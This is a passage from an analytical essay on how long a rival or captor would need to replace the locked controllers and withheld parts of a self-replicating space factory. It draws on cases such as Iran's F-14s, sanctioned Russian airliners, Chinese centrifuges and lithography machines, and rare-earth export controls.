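The cutoff disrupted Russian communications. TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* includes complaints from soldiers asking for donations to buy other radio equipment. The effect on the fighting is harder to measure. In bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026), a source in Ukraine's General Staff said Russian attacks had decreased in some areas. Euromaidan Press' *Almost all Russian coordination relied on illicit Starlink* (2026) links the outage to Ukraine's recapture of 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February. Russia's Defence Ministry claimed two weeks without Starlink had made no difference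 to its drone forces, blue News reports. Each side had reasons to exaggerate, and OSW describes Russian advances elsewhere on the front at about the same time.

A Starlink terminal is useless without satellites that SpaceX controls, so its user gains nothing by defeating a lock inside it. A factory that can run on local instructions doesn't need its maker's network. The closest equivalent to the terminal would be a simple constructor in a broadcast architecture, which follows instructions its maker transmits. Even that would be easier to get working again than the terminal, because a recording of the right instructions could replace the maker's signal.

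### What should happen when contact is lost?

Whoever holds a device can block an order to stop it, as Petrie and colleagues point out about AI chips. A replicator that stops whenever it loses contact avoids this problem, but then anyone who can jam the signal can stop it, including the customer's enemies. A broken receiver would also stop it.

Freitas and Merkle give an example of such a shutdown from televised robot combat. The rules of *BattleBots* required a robot to cut power to its motors and weapons within one second of losing its radio signal. This is sensible in a small arena, where people are close by and someone can restart the robot after the fight, but a factory on another world might have nobody to restart it.

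Permanent disablement, as in the strictest nanofactory, makes every long outage expensive. Suppose a factory has an outage longer than its limit once every 50 years on average. The chance that it disables itself within 20 years is

1 − e^(−20/50) ≈ 33 percent

A customer who had done nothing wrong would lose about 66 of 200 such factories. As with a licence, a longer limit would help both honest customers and captors.

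The maker could instead design the shutdown to be reversible. An outage would then only interrupt production, but a captor would have an intact machine with its keys still inside, and could spend years working on it. The maker could combine the two approaches by designing the machine to stop when it loses contact and to erase its keys only if someone opens the controller.

The maker could also exempt basic functions from the shutdown, as Petrie and colleagues suggest for licences. If the shutdown paused only replication, a two-week outage would just delay an honest customer's next copy by two weeks.

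If the maker goes out of business, every machine may lose contact for good. In 2016 Alphabet's subsidiary Nest, which had bought the maker of the Revolv home-automation hub, shut down the hub's servers, and the hubs stopped working. A similar shutdown could be disastrous for a country that ran its industry on replicators. The maker could leave renewal codes with a neutral party, which would release them if the maker disappeared. This might persuade more customers to buy, but it would also give a rival another organisation to bribe, pressure or rob.

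### Decades on the Moon or an asteroid

Space makes false alarms more likely. Radiation can flip bits in memory and gradually damage sensors. Near the Moon's equator, the surface ranges from about 120°C in the day to about −130°C at night, and a night lasts two weeks. Security modules often treat extreme cold as an attack, because some memory chips hold their contents longer without power when cold. IBM's 4769 module permanently disables itself if it detects tampering, so its owner must always keep it within set ranges of temperature, humidity and air pressure. A lunar version would need a different design and a heater that never failed.

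The battery also limits the module's life. If it lasts ten years and nobody can replace it without triggering the tamper response, the maker must supply each factory with a new module every ten years. A population of 1,000 factories would need about 100 replacements a year, in addition to modules for new copies. The maker might welcome this, because it would work like a termination date. But a late shipment would stop honest customers' factories.

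Batteries powered by tritium decay last longer, but tritium's half-life is about 12 years, so only about a quarter of the power remains after 25 years. Researchers in Germany have developed an enclosure that needs no battery. It derives a key from tiny electrical variations in its mesh, so damaging the mesh changes the key. In a replicator, those variations would have to stay stable through decades of radiation and temperature changes.

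Spacecraft also lose contact for ordinary reasons. In July 2023 a mistaken command pointed Voyager 2's antenna away from Earth, and NASA regained contact two weeks later. On 1 October 2014, engineers were testing a timer that resets NASA's STEREO-B probe after three days without contact. They lost the signal after the reset and didn't hear from the probe again for 22 months. A replicator built to disable itself permanently after a year of silence would have done so before contact resumed. Even healthy machines can lose contact for days or weeks when the Sun comes between them and Earth, so the maker would have to allow for these gaps when setting the limit.

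A relocation lock would be hard to use in these conditions. Current locks rely on GPS and a visit from the manufacturer's staff, and a growing factory would constantly have to move its own excavators and other machines.

The maker might learn of an attack quickly but be unable to respond in time. An alarm from the asteroid belt would reach Earth in 10 to 35 minutes, but NASA's Dawn spacecraft took nearly four years to reach the asteroid Vesta. Guards can recover a stolen nuclear weapon while its lock holds, whereas a captor on Vesta could have years to work on a replicator before anyone arrived.

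## How long it has taken to replace withheld parts

Nobody has captured a replicator, so the best evidence on replacement time comes from buyers of other complex equipment whose suppliers withheld parts, service or knowledge. Fighter aircraft and airliners are distant comparisons. Uranium centrifuges and the machines that print chips are closer because, like replicators, they are used for production.

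These buyers had two different tasks, keeping old units running and making new ones. To keep old units running, a buyer needs spares for whatever wears out, and can strip some machines to repair others. To make new units, the buyer needs every part, including those that almost never fail. A holder of replicators who can only maintain old units can go on producing goods but can't add more replicators. A rival has to be able to make new units as well.

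### Iran's F-14 fighters

Iran ordered 80 F-14 fighters from the American company Grumman in the 1970s and received 79 before the revolution of February 1979. In November of that year, after students seized the US embassy in Tehran, President Carter stopped shipments of military spares. Iran lost its source of parts and the American technicians who maintained the aircraft, and it never received most of the 714 long-range Phoenix missiles it had ordered.

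The Iranian air force tried almost every way to replace withheld parts. It had a large stock of spares, but reportedly struggled at first to find them in a computerised inventory that American contractors had run. It stripped some aircraft to repair others. It also bought stolen parts, and in 1985 US prosecutors charged members of a ring that had taken F-14 components from the US Navy's supply system. Iranian workshops learned to make simpler parts, and engineers adapted a ground-launched missile for the F-14 to carry.

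In February 1985, more than five years after the cut-off, Iran reportedly flew 25 F-14s over Tehran together. Some were still in service four decades later. The United States evidently thought smuggling helped Iran keep them flying. After the US Navy retired its F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon stopped selling surplus parts, Congress banned their sale, and contractors shredded old airframes.

With limited industry, Iran kept part of its F-14 fleet in service for more than forty years but never became able to build a new F-14. In 2018, almost 39 years after the cut-off, it announced production of a missile that appears to derive partly from the Phoenix, but outsiders haven't verified its performance. The fighters Iran does build derive from the American F-5, a smaller and older design.

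### Western jets in Russia

The European Union banned exports of aircraft and aircraft parts to Russia in late February 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Boeing and Airbus soon stopped supplying parts and technical support. Russia kept roughly 400 leased Western jets and put them on its own register, according to a Finnish pilots' representative in MTV Uutiset's *Kyllä, me väärensimme* (2026).

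Airlines have kept the jets flying with parts bought through third countries or taken from other aircraft. *Санкції спрацювали, літаків не вистачає*, from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal, reports that about 700 Boeing and Airbus jets are kept in service this way. HNonline.sk's *V Rusku je každé piate lietadlo uzemnené* (2026) reports that in June 2026, more than four years after the cut-off, 130 of the 673 aircraft at Russia's 11 largest airlines were not flying, which left about four fifths of the fleet in use. Some aircraft are always out of service for maintenance, but Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026) puts the grounded share at double the normal rate.

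Airlines with many newer Western jets have done worse than the average. Nearly 30 percent of the aircraft at large airlines outside the state-controlled Aeroflot Group were out of service. At S7, the biggest private airline, the share was about 32 percent, which The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026) attributes largely to engine problems on its Airbus jets. Sanctions prevented S7 from sending the engines back to their manufacturer, but they don't explain all of its trouble, because faults in one type of modern engine also grounded hundreds of Airbus jets in other countries.

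Russia's large long-distance jets are wearing out sooner than the government expected. In 2022 the transport ministry forecast that 52 would be left by 2030. By February 2026 fewer than 60 of the remaining 93 were in use, according to Verkkouutiset's *Viranomaiset myöntävät* (2026). Ural Airlines plans to dismantle and rebuild its Airbus A320s without Airbus's approval, to extend their lives past 96,000 flight hours. In October 2026 Russia was asking Vietnam to lease it aircraft with crews.

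Safety has suffered too. MTV Uutiset reports that Russian inspectors grounded more than 480 aircraft for varying periods between 2023 and 2025, and that their chief complained of faked maintenance. A rival running unmanned factories on the Moon could take risks with spare parts that an airline can't, because a failure might destroy a machine but wouldn't endanger passengers.

### Airliners with no foreign parts

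Making new airliners has gone much more slowly, even though Russia already had two modern designs and the plants to assemble them. The smaller one, the Superjet, had Franco-Russian engines and many other foreign components. Its manufacturer stopped series production in 2022. About 160 of the old model still fly, and regulators have extended the life of their engines so the planes can keep flying until 2028 or 2029, according to Interfax's *Российский двигатель для "Суперджета" получил сертификат для серийного производства* (2026).

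The replacement aircraft, the SJ-100, uses Russian systems throughout. Its new engine was certified in June 2026. By 8 October the aircraft had completed 233 of its 294 certification flights, according to Kommersant's *Sukhoi Superjet-100 завершил почти 80% летных испытаний* (2026). The head of Russia's aviation agency hopes to finish certification in the first quarter of 2027. Officials have said deliveries could start as early as the end of 2026, but Kommersant explains that an aircraft handed over before certification would stay with the manufacturer. If certification finishes in early 2027, replacing the foreign parts will have taken about five years.

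The larger MC-21 was even closer to service when the supplies stopped. Russia had certified a version with American engines in December 2021. The redesigned aircraft has Russian engines, a wing of Russian composite material and other domestic components. *Russia Is Betting on the MC-21 to Reverse Its Aviation Decline* (Roslyakov, 2026) describes the domestic components as heavier and costlier than the foreign ones. In October 2025 the aviation agency said five of the aircraft's more than 200 systems and subsystems still had to be replaced. Each replacement must be tested separately before engineers can install it in the aircraft and test it again.

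In June 2026 the chief designer counted 101 of 232 certification flights as complete (Centrum.cz, *Rusko chce s MC-21 vyzrát na Airbus i Boeing*, 2026). In October the aviation agency counted 115 of 301. If both were counting the same programme, the number of flights remaining rose from 131 to 186. Officials still plan to certify the aircraft in summer 2027, and the first contract calls for eight deliveries that year and ten in 2028 (360.ru, *«Аэрофлот» ждет первые МС-21 в 2027 году*, 2026). Aeroflot's chief executive expects the first delivery between September and December 2027 (Белкин, *МС-21 для "Аэрофлота"*, 2026), which would be about five and a half years after the main cut-off.

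The manufacturer says the MC-21 can fly 3,830 kilometres with 175 passengers, about 60 percent as far as an Airbus A320neo. It can still reach most Russian cities from Moscow. Nobody outside the company has checked its fuel consumption, because no airline has flown it yet.

The five-year figure also leaves out earlier work. The larger engine was certified by 2018, and development of the smaller one began well before the invasion. American sanctions had already forced a change of wing material. Despite this head start on some of the hardest parts, Russian factories produced only 13 aircraft between 2022 and 2025, according to 24 Kanal.

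### Russian centrifuges in China

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning a uranium compound more than a thousand times a second, so that the heavier molecules collect near the wall. Each machine separates only a little, so a plant links thousands of them. Under agreements that began in the early 1990s, Russia supplied China with centrifuge plants at Hanzhong and Lanzhou. Their combined annual capacity was about 1.5 million separative work units, the industry's measure of enrichment. By most accounts, Russia sold the machines without the technology for making them.

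The first Russian-equipped plant started up in about 1997. In about 2010 a plant with Chinese-made centrifuges began operating at Lanzhou, and in 2013 the China National Nuclear Corporation announced that it could enrich uranium on an industrial scale with its own machines. China therefore took 13 to 16 years to go from a working foreign plant to domestic ones. The Chinese machines were good enough to build in very large numbers. Hui Zhang, a researcher at Harvard, estimated in 2015 that China had an enrichment capacity of about 4.5 million units a year and that Chinese machines provided two thirds of it.

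China may have reverse engineered its centrifuge from Russian machines, but this is an inference. Chinese engineers ran Russian machines for more than a decade and could have opened some of them, and Western analysts have long suspected that the domestic design draws on the Russian one. However, China had been researching centrifuges since the late 1950s, its nuclear corporation describes the design as its own work, and no one has published a comparison of the two machines' interiors.

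Russia also never cut China off. It agreed to supply another plant as late as 2008, so China had no urgent reason to finish its own machine, and a buyer under more pressure might have finished sooner. Still, the case shows that a holder with a large industry and patience can go from running foreign machines to making good ones in bulk. A maker that had sold replicators on the same terms would have kept its customer dependent for more than a decade, then had to compete with it.

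### Chinese machines for printing chips

Lithography machines project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for advanced ones. Most modern chips depend on its immersion machines, which shine deep-ultraviolet light through a layer of water to print finer lines. Its extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest lines.

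China has never been able to buy an EUV machine. It bought many immersion machines and can still buy some older models, but since September 2023 the Dutch government has required export licences for the more advanced ones. Chinese chipmakers have responded partly by getting more out of the machines they own. In 2023 the chipmaker SMIC was making fairly advanced processors for a Huawei phone by exposing the same layer several times. This takes longer and spoils more chips, but it doesn't require a new kind of machine.

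China began mass production of its own immersion machines in July 2026, according to an unnamed source quoted in Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*. The producer, Aishengna, is a state-owned Shanghai company that has absorbed teams from older lithography firms. The Information had reported plans for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML expects to deliver about 130 in 2026.

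The machines need more testing and are still far from matching ASML's, Potkin's source said. JP Morgan analysts warned that building a few machines is different from building ones that print thousands of wafers reliably. Bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML* reports that most of the components are Chinese, but some critical ones come from Japan, and late deliveries by Chinese suppliers are holding up production. China has therefore replaced part of its dependence on the Netherlands with dependence on Japan, which also restricts exports of chipmaking equipment.

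In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that China wouldn't have immersion machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) treats the July news as an embarrassment for that forecast. But five machines a year that still need testing are not yet commercial scale, so the forecast could turn out to be right.

The first deliveries of the substitute are due in 2026, about three years after the Dutch licence rule. But staff joined Aishengna from firms including Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which has been working on lithography since 2002. A rival that started from nothing at the cut-off should expect to take much closer to SMEE's 24 years than to three, unless it could hire people who already knew the work.

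SMEE's own products may be a better guide to what a replicator needs. In November 2026 the company showed a new generation of dry lithography machines, an older type that prints coarser circuits. More than 90 percent of their key parts are Chinese, according to HK01's *國產化率破90%突破封鎖 新一代光刻機步入量產 關鍵部件全自主*. SMEE's machines have processed over 10 million wafers and run more than 92 percent of the time, according to ixbt.com. These are the manufacturer's claims. Many industrial controllers use only coarse circuits, although a new phone needs finer ones.

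### The extreme-ultraviolet prototype

Starting in 2018, the United States pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The Reuters report, *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West* (Potkin), relies mainly on two people with knowledge of the project, which Huawei helps to coordinate. They said the machine produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

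The project used most of the methods Iran had, with far more money. Its staff salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the buyer. They also used export-restricted parts from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates took components apart and put them back together while a camera filmed each desk, and they earned bonuses for successful reassembly.

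China's most valuable import was foreign-trained chip specialists, whom it offered signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). The team included former ASML engineers, some working under false names, and Potkin's sources said that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without them. China had no complete EUV machine to study, and what these engineers remembered partly made up for that. Even if a maker kept all its replicators out of a rival's hands, the rival could still learn the design from the maker's retired staff.

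ASML's machines weigh 180 tons and are about the size of a school bus. The Chinese team failed to match that size and made its prototype many times larger to get more power. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor. Its main weakness is the optics, because the team couldn't obtain mirrors as good as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

The government's target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Counting from 2018, that would be ten to twelve years. ASML took nearly two decades to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. The Chinese team, which has the advantage of knowing that the method works, would be faster if it met either date.

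By late 2026 there was still no public evidence that China's EUV lithography machine had made a chip. In August, James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, described it as a prototype that had made no chips. The news since then has been about light sources, which are only one component of the machine. In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a light source that it says is 90 percent Chinese and three to five years from mass production (Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). It can run for more than 100 hours at a time, but its stated output is just over 15 watts, and commercial machines need hundreds (ixbt.com (2026), in *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии*).

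With the same optics, a 15-watt source would take 20 times as long to expose a wafer as a 300-watt one. That would be too slow for a chipmaker competing for customers, but a rival that needed only a few thousand chips for its own machines might accept the delay if the source kept running and the chips worked.

In November another company, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million to develop a different source. Its founder says the prototype is already useful for inspecting chips and testing coatings, according to ixbt.com, which adds that an industrial lithography machine is a long way off. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. They suspect such announcements are meant to attract funding and persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. One of them, Ahn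 Jin-ho of Hanyang University, recalled similar excitement a few years ago over a less advanced Chinese lithography machine and said he had yet to hear of it in mass production.

The sceptics' estimates differ from those of people close to the project by at least six years, a large gap for an industry that might double every year. Both groups have reasons to bias their estimates, since the project's backers want money and the South Korean experts come from a country whose chipmakers compete with China's.

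### Nvidia's H20 and the fear of a hidden switch

A customer who knows about a dependency may start developing a replacement before the supplier withholds the part. If so, a maker that disclosed its machines' built-in dependencies would shorten the delay caused by withholding parts.

Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened AI chip, to comply with US limits on exports to China. At the end of July 2025, China's cybersecurity agency summoned the company to explain whether the chip contained back doors, citing calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips have no back doors or kill switches. The agency published no evidence of any. In August, Chinese officials reportedly advised companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, and Nvidia reportedly told suppliers to pause production.

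Sales of Nvidia's H20 did collapse, from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million two quarters later, with none to customers in China in the quarter between. But the US government caused the first part of the fall by requiring a licence for the chip from April. It allowed sales again only in July, shortly before the summons.

Several things may explain what followed. Beijing had wanted Chinese companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic designers since long before the summons. The H20 was a deliberately inferior product, and an American minister had said publicly that the aim was to sell China enough to keep its developers "addicted" to American technology. Officials in Beijing reportedly took offence. American export rules had also changed so often that any buyer had reason to worry about the next order, regardless of what was in the chip.

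Chinese technology companies still wanted Nvidia's chips, according to many reports. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing had conditionally approved purchases by several of them of the H200, a much more powerful Nvidia chip. If officials had mainly feared a hidden switch, a better chip from the same company should have worried them at least as much. The accusation may have been sincere, but it was also a convenient argument for a policy Beijing already had.

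The H20 dispute is therefore poor evidence that fear of a kill switch speeds up substitution. It does show that a government can reject a productive machine its own companies want, and that a supplier's denial may not end its suspicions. A maker of replicators would have even more trouble denying such a control, because its machines would actually contain a lock.

### Rare earths in 2010 and 2025

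China's restrictions on rare earths show more clearly how buyers respond to a known dependency, because there was no hidden mechanism to find. Magnets and other components need these metals, and in 2010 China mined more than 95 percent of the world's supply. That July, it cut its export quotas sharply. In September, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat, traders reported that shipments to Japan had stopped for about two months. China denied ordering an embargo, and researchers still disagree about how complete it was.

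Some rare earth prices rose more than tenfold by mid-2011. Japan's government and the trading company Sojitz put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian mining company. Lynas opened a processing plant in Malaysia about two years after the crisis began. Manufacturers recycled polishing powder and designed motors that used less of the scarcest metals, and in 2016 Honda announced a hybrid-car motor that needed no heavy rare earths. Japan got about 90 percent of its rare earths from China before the crisis and about 60 percent a decade later.

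Then prices fell, and much of the effort stopped. Molycorp, an American company that had reopened a mine in California, went bankrupt in 2015. Buyers preferred cheap Chinese metal to more expensive metal from a secure supply.

In April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths and for magnets containing them. Its magnet exports in May were about three quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford briefly closed a plant in Chicago, and Suzuki paused production of one of its cars. China widened the controls in October and suspended the added controls a month later.

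Buyers moved quickly to pay for alternatives. In July the US Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which now owns Molycorp's old mine. It also guaranteed the company a price well above the market price for ten years, so that cheap Chinese metal couldn't ruin it as it had ruined Molycorp. The deal includes a large new magnet factory due to start in 2028.

Lynas produced dysprosium, a heavy rare earth, in Malaysia in May 2025, becoming the first company to do so commercially outside China. This was almost 15 years after the first scare. It was only about a month after the new controls, so the work must have started before them.

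Export controls and high prices prompted these responses, and government money kept some of them going. None of the buyers was reacting to a secret lock. Japan had adopted a plan for securing rare metals in 2009, before the boat incident. The two episodes suggest that when a supplier restricts a part, substitution projects start within months, but that they take years to produce anything and may be abandoned if the part becomes cheap again. A maker could slow its customers' search for alternatives by selling vitamins cheaply and not withholding them until it needed to.

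### The times compared

| Equipment | Supply cut or restricted | Old units | New units made without the supplier | Time | Quality of the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's F-14s | November 1979 | Some flew for over 40 years | None | No substitute after 46 years | Iran's own fighters are smaller and based on an older design |
| Western jets in Russia | Early 2022 | About four fifths of the largest airlines' fleets flying in mid-2026 | None | No copies | Not applicable |
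| SJ-100 | Early 2022 | About 160 older Superjets still in use | Due in 2027 | About 5 years, if on schedule | Not yet certified |
| MC-21 | Wing material from 2018, most other parts in 2022 | None in airline service | Due in late 2027 | About 5½ years from 2022, if on schedule | About 60 percent of the A320neo's range |
| Centrifuges in China | Never cut off; Russia withheld the technology | Kept running | 2010 to 2013 | 13 to 16 years from the first Russian plant | Good enough for large commercial plants |
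| Immersion lithography | Partly, from 2023 | Kept running | First deliveries due in 2026 | 3 years from the Dutch rule, 24 from SMEE's founding | Well behind ASML; some Japanese parts |
| EUV lithography | From 2018 | China never had any | Prototype in 2025; chips planned for 2028 to 2030 | 7 years to a prototype, 10 to 12 to chips if on schedule | No chips reported by late 2026 |

Whenever the buyer already had units, those units kept running. New units took at least five years when the buyer already owned the design. The centrifuges, whose design the buyer did not own, took more than ten. The immersion machines look like an exception only if the time is counted from 2023.

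The seven cases in the table are too few to support an average. They are included because they became public, which happens when governments quarrel over a case. A factory that replaced a withheld bearing in a month would not have made the news, nor would a buyer that quietly gave up. Several of the dates are official targets in programmes that have missed earlier targets.

The buyers had very different resources. China could put thousands of engineers and a large chip industry to work on lithography, while Iran had a small aircraft industry and was at war. All of them had roads, power stations, universities and foreign sellers willing to break the rules. A rival with one captured factory on an asteroid would have none of these nearby, although it might have a whole country on Earth supporting it.

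Human engineers did all this work, and better automated design could shorten it. The machines also could not help much with building their own replacements. A lithography machine prints chips but cannot grind mirrors, and an F-14 does not manufacture anything. A captured replicator could make some of the equipment for its own missing parts, so its holder might need less time than these buyers did.

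## Whether the dependency would hold against a rival space industry

Suppose a maker cuts off a customer, or loses a replicator to a thief. Its belief that the new owner can't turn that unit into a rival industry rests on six premises:

1. Every copy needs the item that the maker controls, which may be a part, a material, an instruction or a permission.
2. The rival can't get the item from anyone else.
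3. The rival can't make it.
4. The rival can't redesign the machine to work without it.
5. The rival can't remove or get round the lock, if there is one.
6. The resulting delay is long compared with the doubling time of the maker's industry.

With enough time and money, a rival could probably do everything this list rules out. The premises are more plausible if "can't make it" means "can't make it for many years".

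### Testing the premises

A maker can design a machine so that every copy needs the controlled item, but a rival doesn't have to build exact copies. The rival could keep adding simpler machines without chips, like those in Jensen's asteroid plan, as long as it had enough chip-controlled robots to build and maintain them.

Whether the rival can get the item elsewhere depends on what the item is and who controls transport. Many companies sell ordinary control chips, and Iran and Russia kept buying forbidden aircraft parts through middlemen for years. The maker has a better chance of keeping the rival dependent if nobody else sells the chip or can reach the rival to deliver it.

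If the item is a chip, making it is probably the slowest option. In the historical cases, Russia took about five years to produce new aircraft without foreign parts, even though it already had the designs, and China took more than ten to produce centrifuges.

It is harder to judge whether a rival could redesign the machines to work without vitamin parts. Ellery's group has printed motors that need no rare-earth magnets, but nobody has shown that chip-free electronics can run an unmanned factory.

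The lock adds little to the dependency if the rival can replace the locked controller. It matters most when the locked chip is itself a vitamin part and the rival has no other chips.

### Three kinds of rival

The answer is different for a state with its own chip industry on Earth, a buyer without one, and an isolated colony. The judgements in the table are rough because nobody has tested any of this on a replicator.

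| Can the rival... | State with a chip industry | Buyer without one | Isolated colony |
|---|---|---|---|
| get the item elsewhere? | Yes, for ordinary chips | Yes, if any chip-making country will sell | No, while no ships come |
| make it? | Yes, for older kinds of chip | Probably not within ten years | Probably not for decades |
| redesign the machine? | Yes, with years of software work | Perhaps, with outside help | Only in a much cruder form |
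| get round the lock? | Probably, with its own controllers | Probably, with bought controllers | Doubtful, with few spares to experiment on |

A state with a chip industry can launch its own chips to the captured factory. Its main task is to write the control software, which took fifty engineers about three years in the earlier example.

Such a state might not need the captured unit at all. Metzger and colleagues estimate that 12 tonnes of equipment landed on the Moon could start an industry. They estimate that each kilogram landed requires about four in low Earth orbit, so at $10,000 a kilogram the launches to orbit would cost about $0.5 billion. That figure excludes developing the machines, operating them and getting them from orbit to the Moon. The captured unit would mainly serve as a working example that saves the state some of the development.

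A buyer without a chip industry needs help from a country that has one. A state competing with the maker would have a good reason to help, because once it had written software for one captured factory, it could sell controllers to all the maker's unhappy customers. The maker could prevent this only with the cooperation of every country that makes suitable chips. The buyer would still depend on a foreign supplier, but could now bargain with more than one.

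An isolated colony is in the weakest position. A friendly state could send it designs and software by radio but not chips, so the dependency might hold there for decades. However, a small colony that nobody supplies is also the least likely of the three to found an industry that worries the maker.

### The fastest route sets the replacement time

Suppose a captured factory needs a locked control chip that only the maker sells. The rival has stolen a large supply of these chips but can't unlock them. It has four possible ways to start copying the factory, with invented times:

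| Route | Time |
|---|---|
| Buy ordinary controllers and write new software | 3 years |
| Break the lock on the stolen chips | 6 years |
| Redesign the factory to work without chips | 9 years |
| Build a chip plant | 12 years |

The replacement time is three years because the rival can buy controllers in that time, and breaking the lock would take six. Making the lock twice as hard to break would lengthen that route to 12 years but leave the replacement time at three. If the maker instead stopped everyone from selling controllers to the rival, the replacement time would rise to six years, and the maker would have to improve the lock to raise it further.

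Freitas and Merkle similarly argue that limiting the number of generations isn't a complete safeguard without also limiting how many offspring each machine can have, and vice versa.

A second vitamin can help where a stronger lock doesn't, because the rival has to replace both. If each copy also needs a special bearing that takes five years to replace by the fastest route, and separate teams work on the chip and the bearing, then

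replacement time = the longer of 3 years and 5 years = 5 years

The two delays may not be independent, though, because a former employee who knew how to make the bearing and had a readable copy of the control software could shorten both.

The rival also has to find the fastest of the four routes. A rich state can try them all at once. A poorer one that puts all its engineers to work on the lock will take six years, even though it could have finished in three by another route.

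### What a stalled factory can build

A captured replicator that has run out of vitamins can still help its holder make the missing parts. Ellery argues that even the simplest self-replicating machine can build more complex ones. For example, one that can't make chips may be able to make most of a chip plant.

In the earlier example, a rival captures a 100-tonne unit with 15 tonnes of vitamins, enough for 15 copies. Suppose a small chip plant weighs 2,000 tonnes, of which 1,900 are walls, tanks, pipes, furnaces and frames that the captured machines can make. If the rival uses all its vitamins to build copies, its 16 units together produce 1,600 tonnes a year and make those parts in about 14 months.

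But the chip plant needs controllers too. In Metzger and colleagues' plan, the first chip-making machines on the Moon contain chips from Earth. A rival that has put every controller into a new replicator has none left for the plant, unless it takes some replicators apart. It might do better to stop at eight units and keep the other eight sets of vitamins. Making the heavy parts would then take nearly two and a half years instead of 14 months, but the rival could run the plant once it was finished.

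The remaining 100 tonnes would probably take much longer. They include lenses, precise moving tables and very pure chemicals, which the captured machines can't make at first. Crude tools can sometimes produce better ones. In the 19th century, the engineer Joseph Whitworth promoted a way to make very flat metal plates without a flatter plate as a model, by comparing three rough plates in pairs and scraping off the high spots. A rival would have to find similar methods for dozens of parts, and would need people or machines to do the careful work.

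### Going back to cruder machines

A rival could also do without the vitamin part by building an older kind of industry. Metzger and colleagues want their first robots on the Moon to build something like the machines of the 1700s, then advance through the technology of the 1800s and 1900s within a few decades. They expect this to go faster than it did on Earth because engineers already know the technology and Earth would supply the early robots and electronics.

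A rival that the maker has cut off would have the knowledge but would not receive the shipments. Losing them would be serious, because the crude machines in the plan need robots with modern cameras and computers to assemble and repair them.

Jensen goes further in replacing electronics with mechanical control, because semiconductors require pure materials and parts accurate to a micrometre. Jensen quotes Jason Dunn of the company Made In Space, who calls such old technology "well understood, reliable, and easy to build from simple parts". But Jensen's plan still uses chips in the robots that do the most varied work.

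A large colony might be able to replace its missing controllers with human labour. Factories ran without chips for two centuries because workers watched the machines, fed them and assembled the products. Metzger and colleagues cite O'Neill's estimate from the 1980s that an orbiting colony would need more than 10,000 people doing manufacturing work to pay for itself. Colonists fighting for independence might not care about profit, but they would still need food. Metzger and colleagues also mention the engineer Robert Zubrin's objection that growing food for the workers would take a huge amount of energy.

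### What a delay is worth

The value of a delay depends on how many times the maker's industry doubles before the rival can copy its machine. Suppose a maker keeps one replicator and sells another, and the customer becomes a rival. If the maker's industry doubles every D years and the replacement time is T years, then when the rival is ready to start copying, the maker's industry is

2^(T/D)

times as large as the rival's.

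If the maker's units double every year and the rival needs four years to replace the dependency, the maker has 16 units by the time the rival can start copying its one. Suppose the rival would otherwise have taken six years to build its own replicator, by which time the maker would have had 64 units. Letting the rival get a unit cut the maker's lead from 64-fold to 16-fold. Without the dependency, the rival could have started copying at once, and the lead would have disappeared.

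The same hypothetical gives very different results at other speeds:

| Growth of the maker's industry | Lead if the rival uses the sold unit (4 years) | Lead if the rival builds its own (6 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 256-fold | 4,096-fold |
| Doubles every year | 16-fold | 64-fold |
| Doubles every 5 years | 1.7-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Doubles every year for 2 years, then grows 3 percent a year | 4.2-fold | 4.5-fold |

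If a dependency would take more than six years to overcome, the rival in this example would ignore the captured unit and build its own, so the maker gains nothing by making the dependency harder to overcome than that.

### How fast the maker's industry might double

The one-year figure comes from essays about a fully automated economy on Earth. *The industrial explosion* argues that if AI did all the mental work, robot factories using current physical technology could replicate about once a year. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* gets a similar result from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others.

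*The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first part of a series, explains why the tables are useful. Once machines do all the work, growth depends on how fast the economy's machines can make another full set of themselves, and the tables show everything this would take. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, an interview about the series, reports roughly annual doubling even with heavy regulation. The two sources share a method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Both also start from an economy that already has every industry it needs, unlike a new factory on the Moon. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, most economists expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth.

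Some space designs would grow faster. Ellery's lunar factories, which each make two copies every six months, would double in number in less than four months. At the slow end, *The industrial explosion* notes that the most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years. Under Turyshev's less favourable assumptions, a generation of Metzger's first lunar machines could take more than eight years.

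### Does the lead last?

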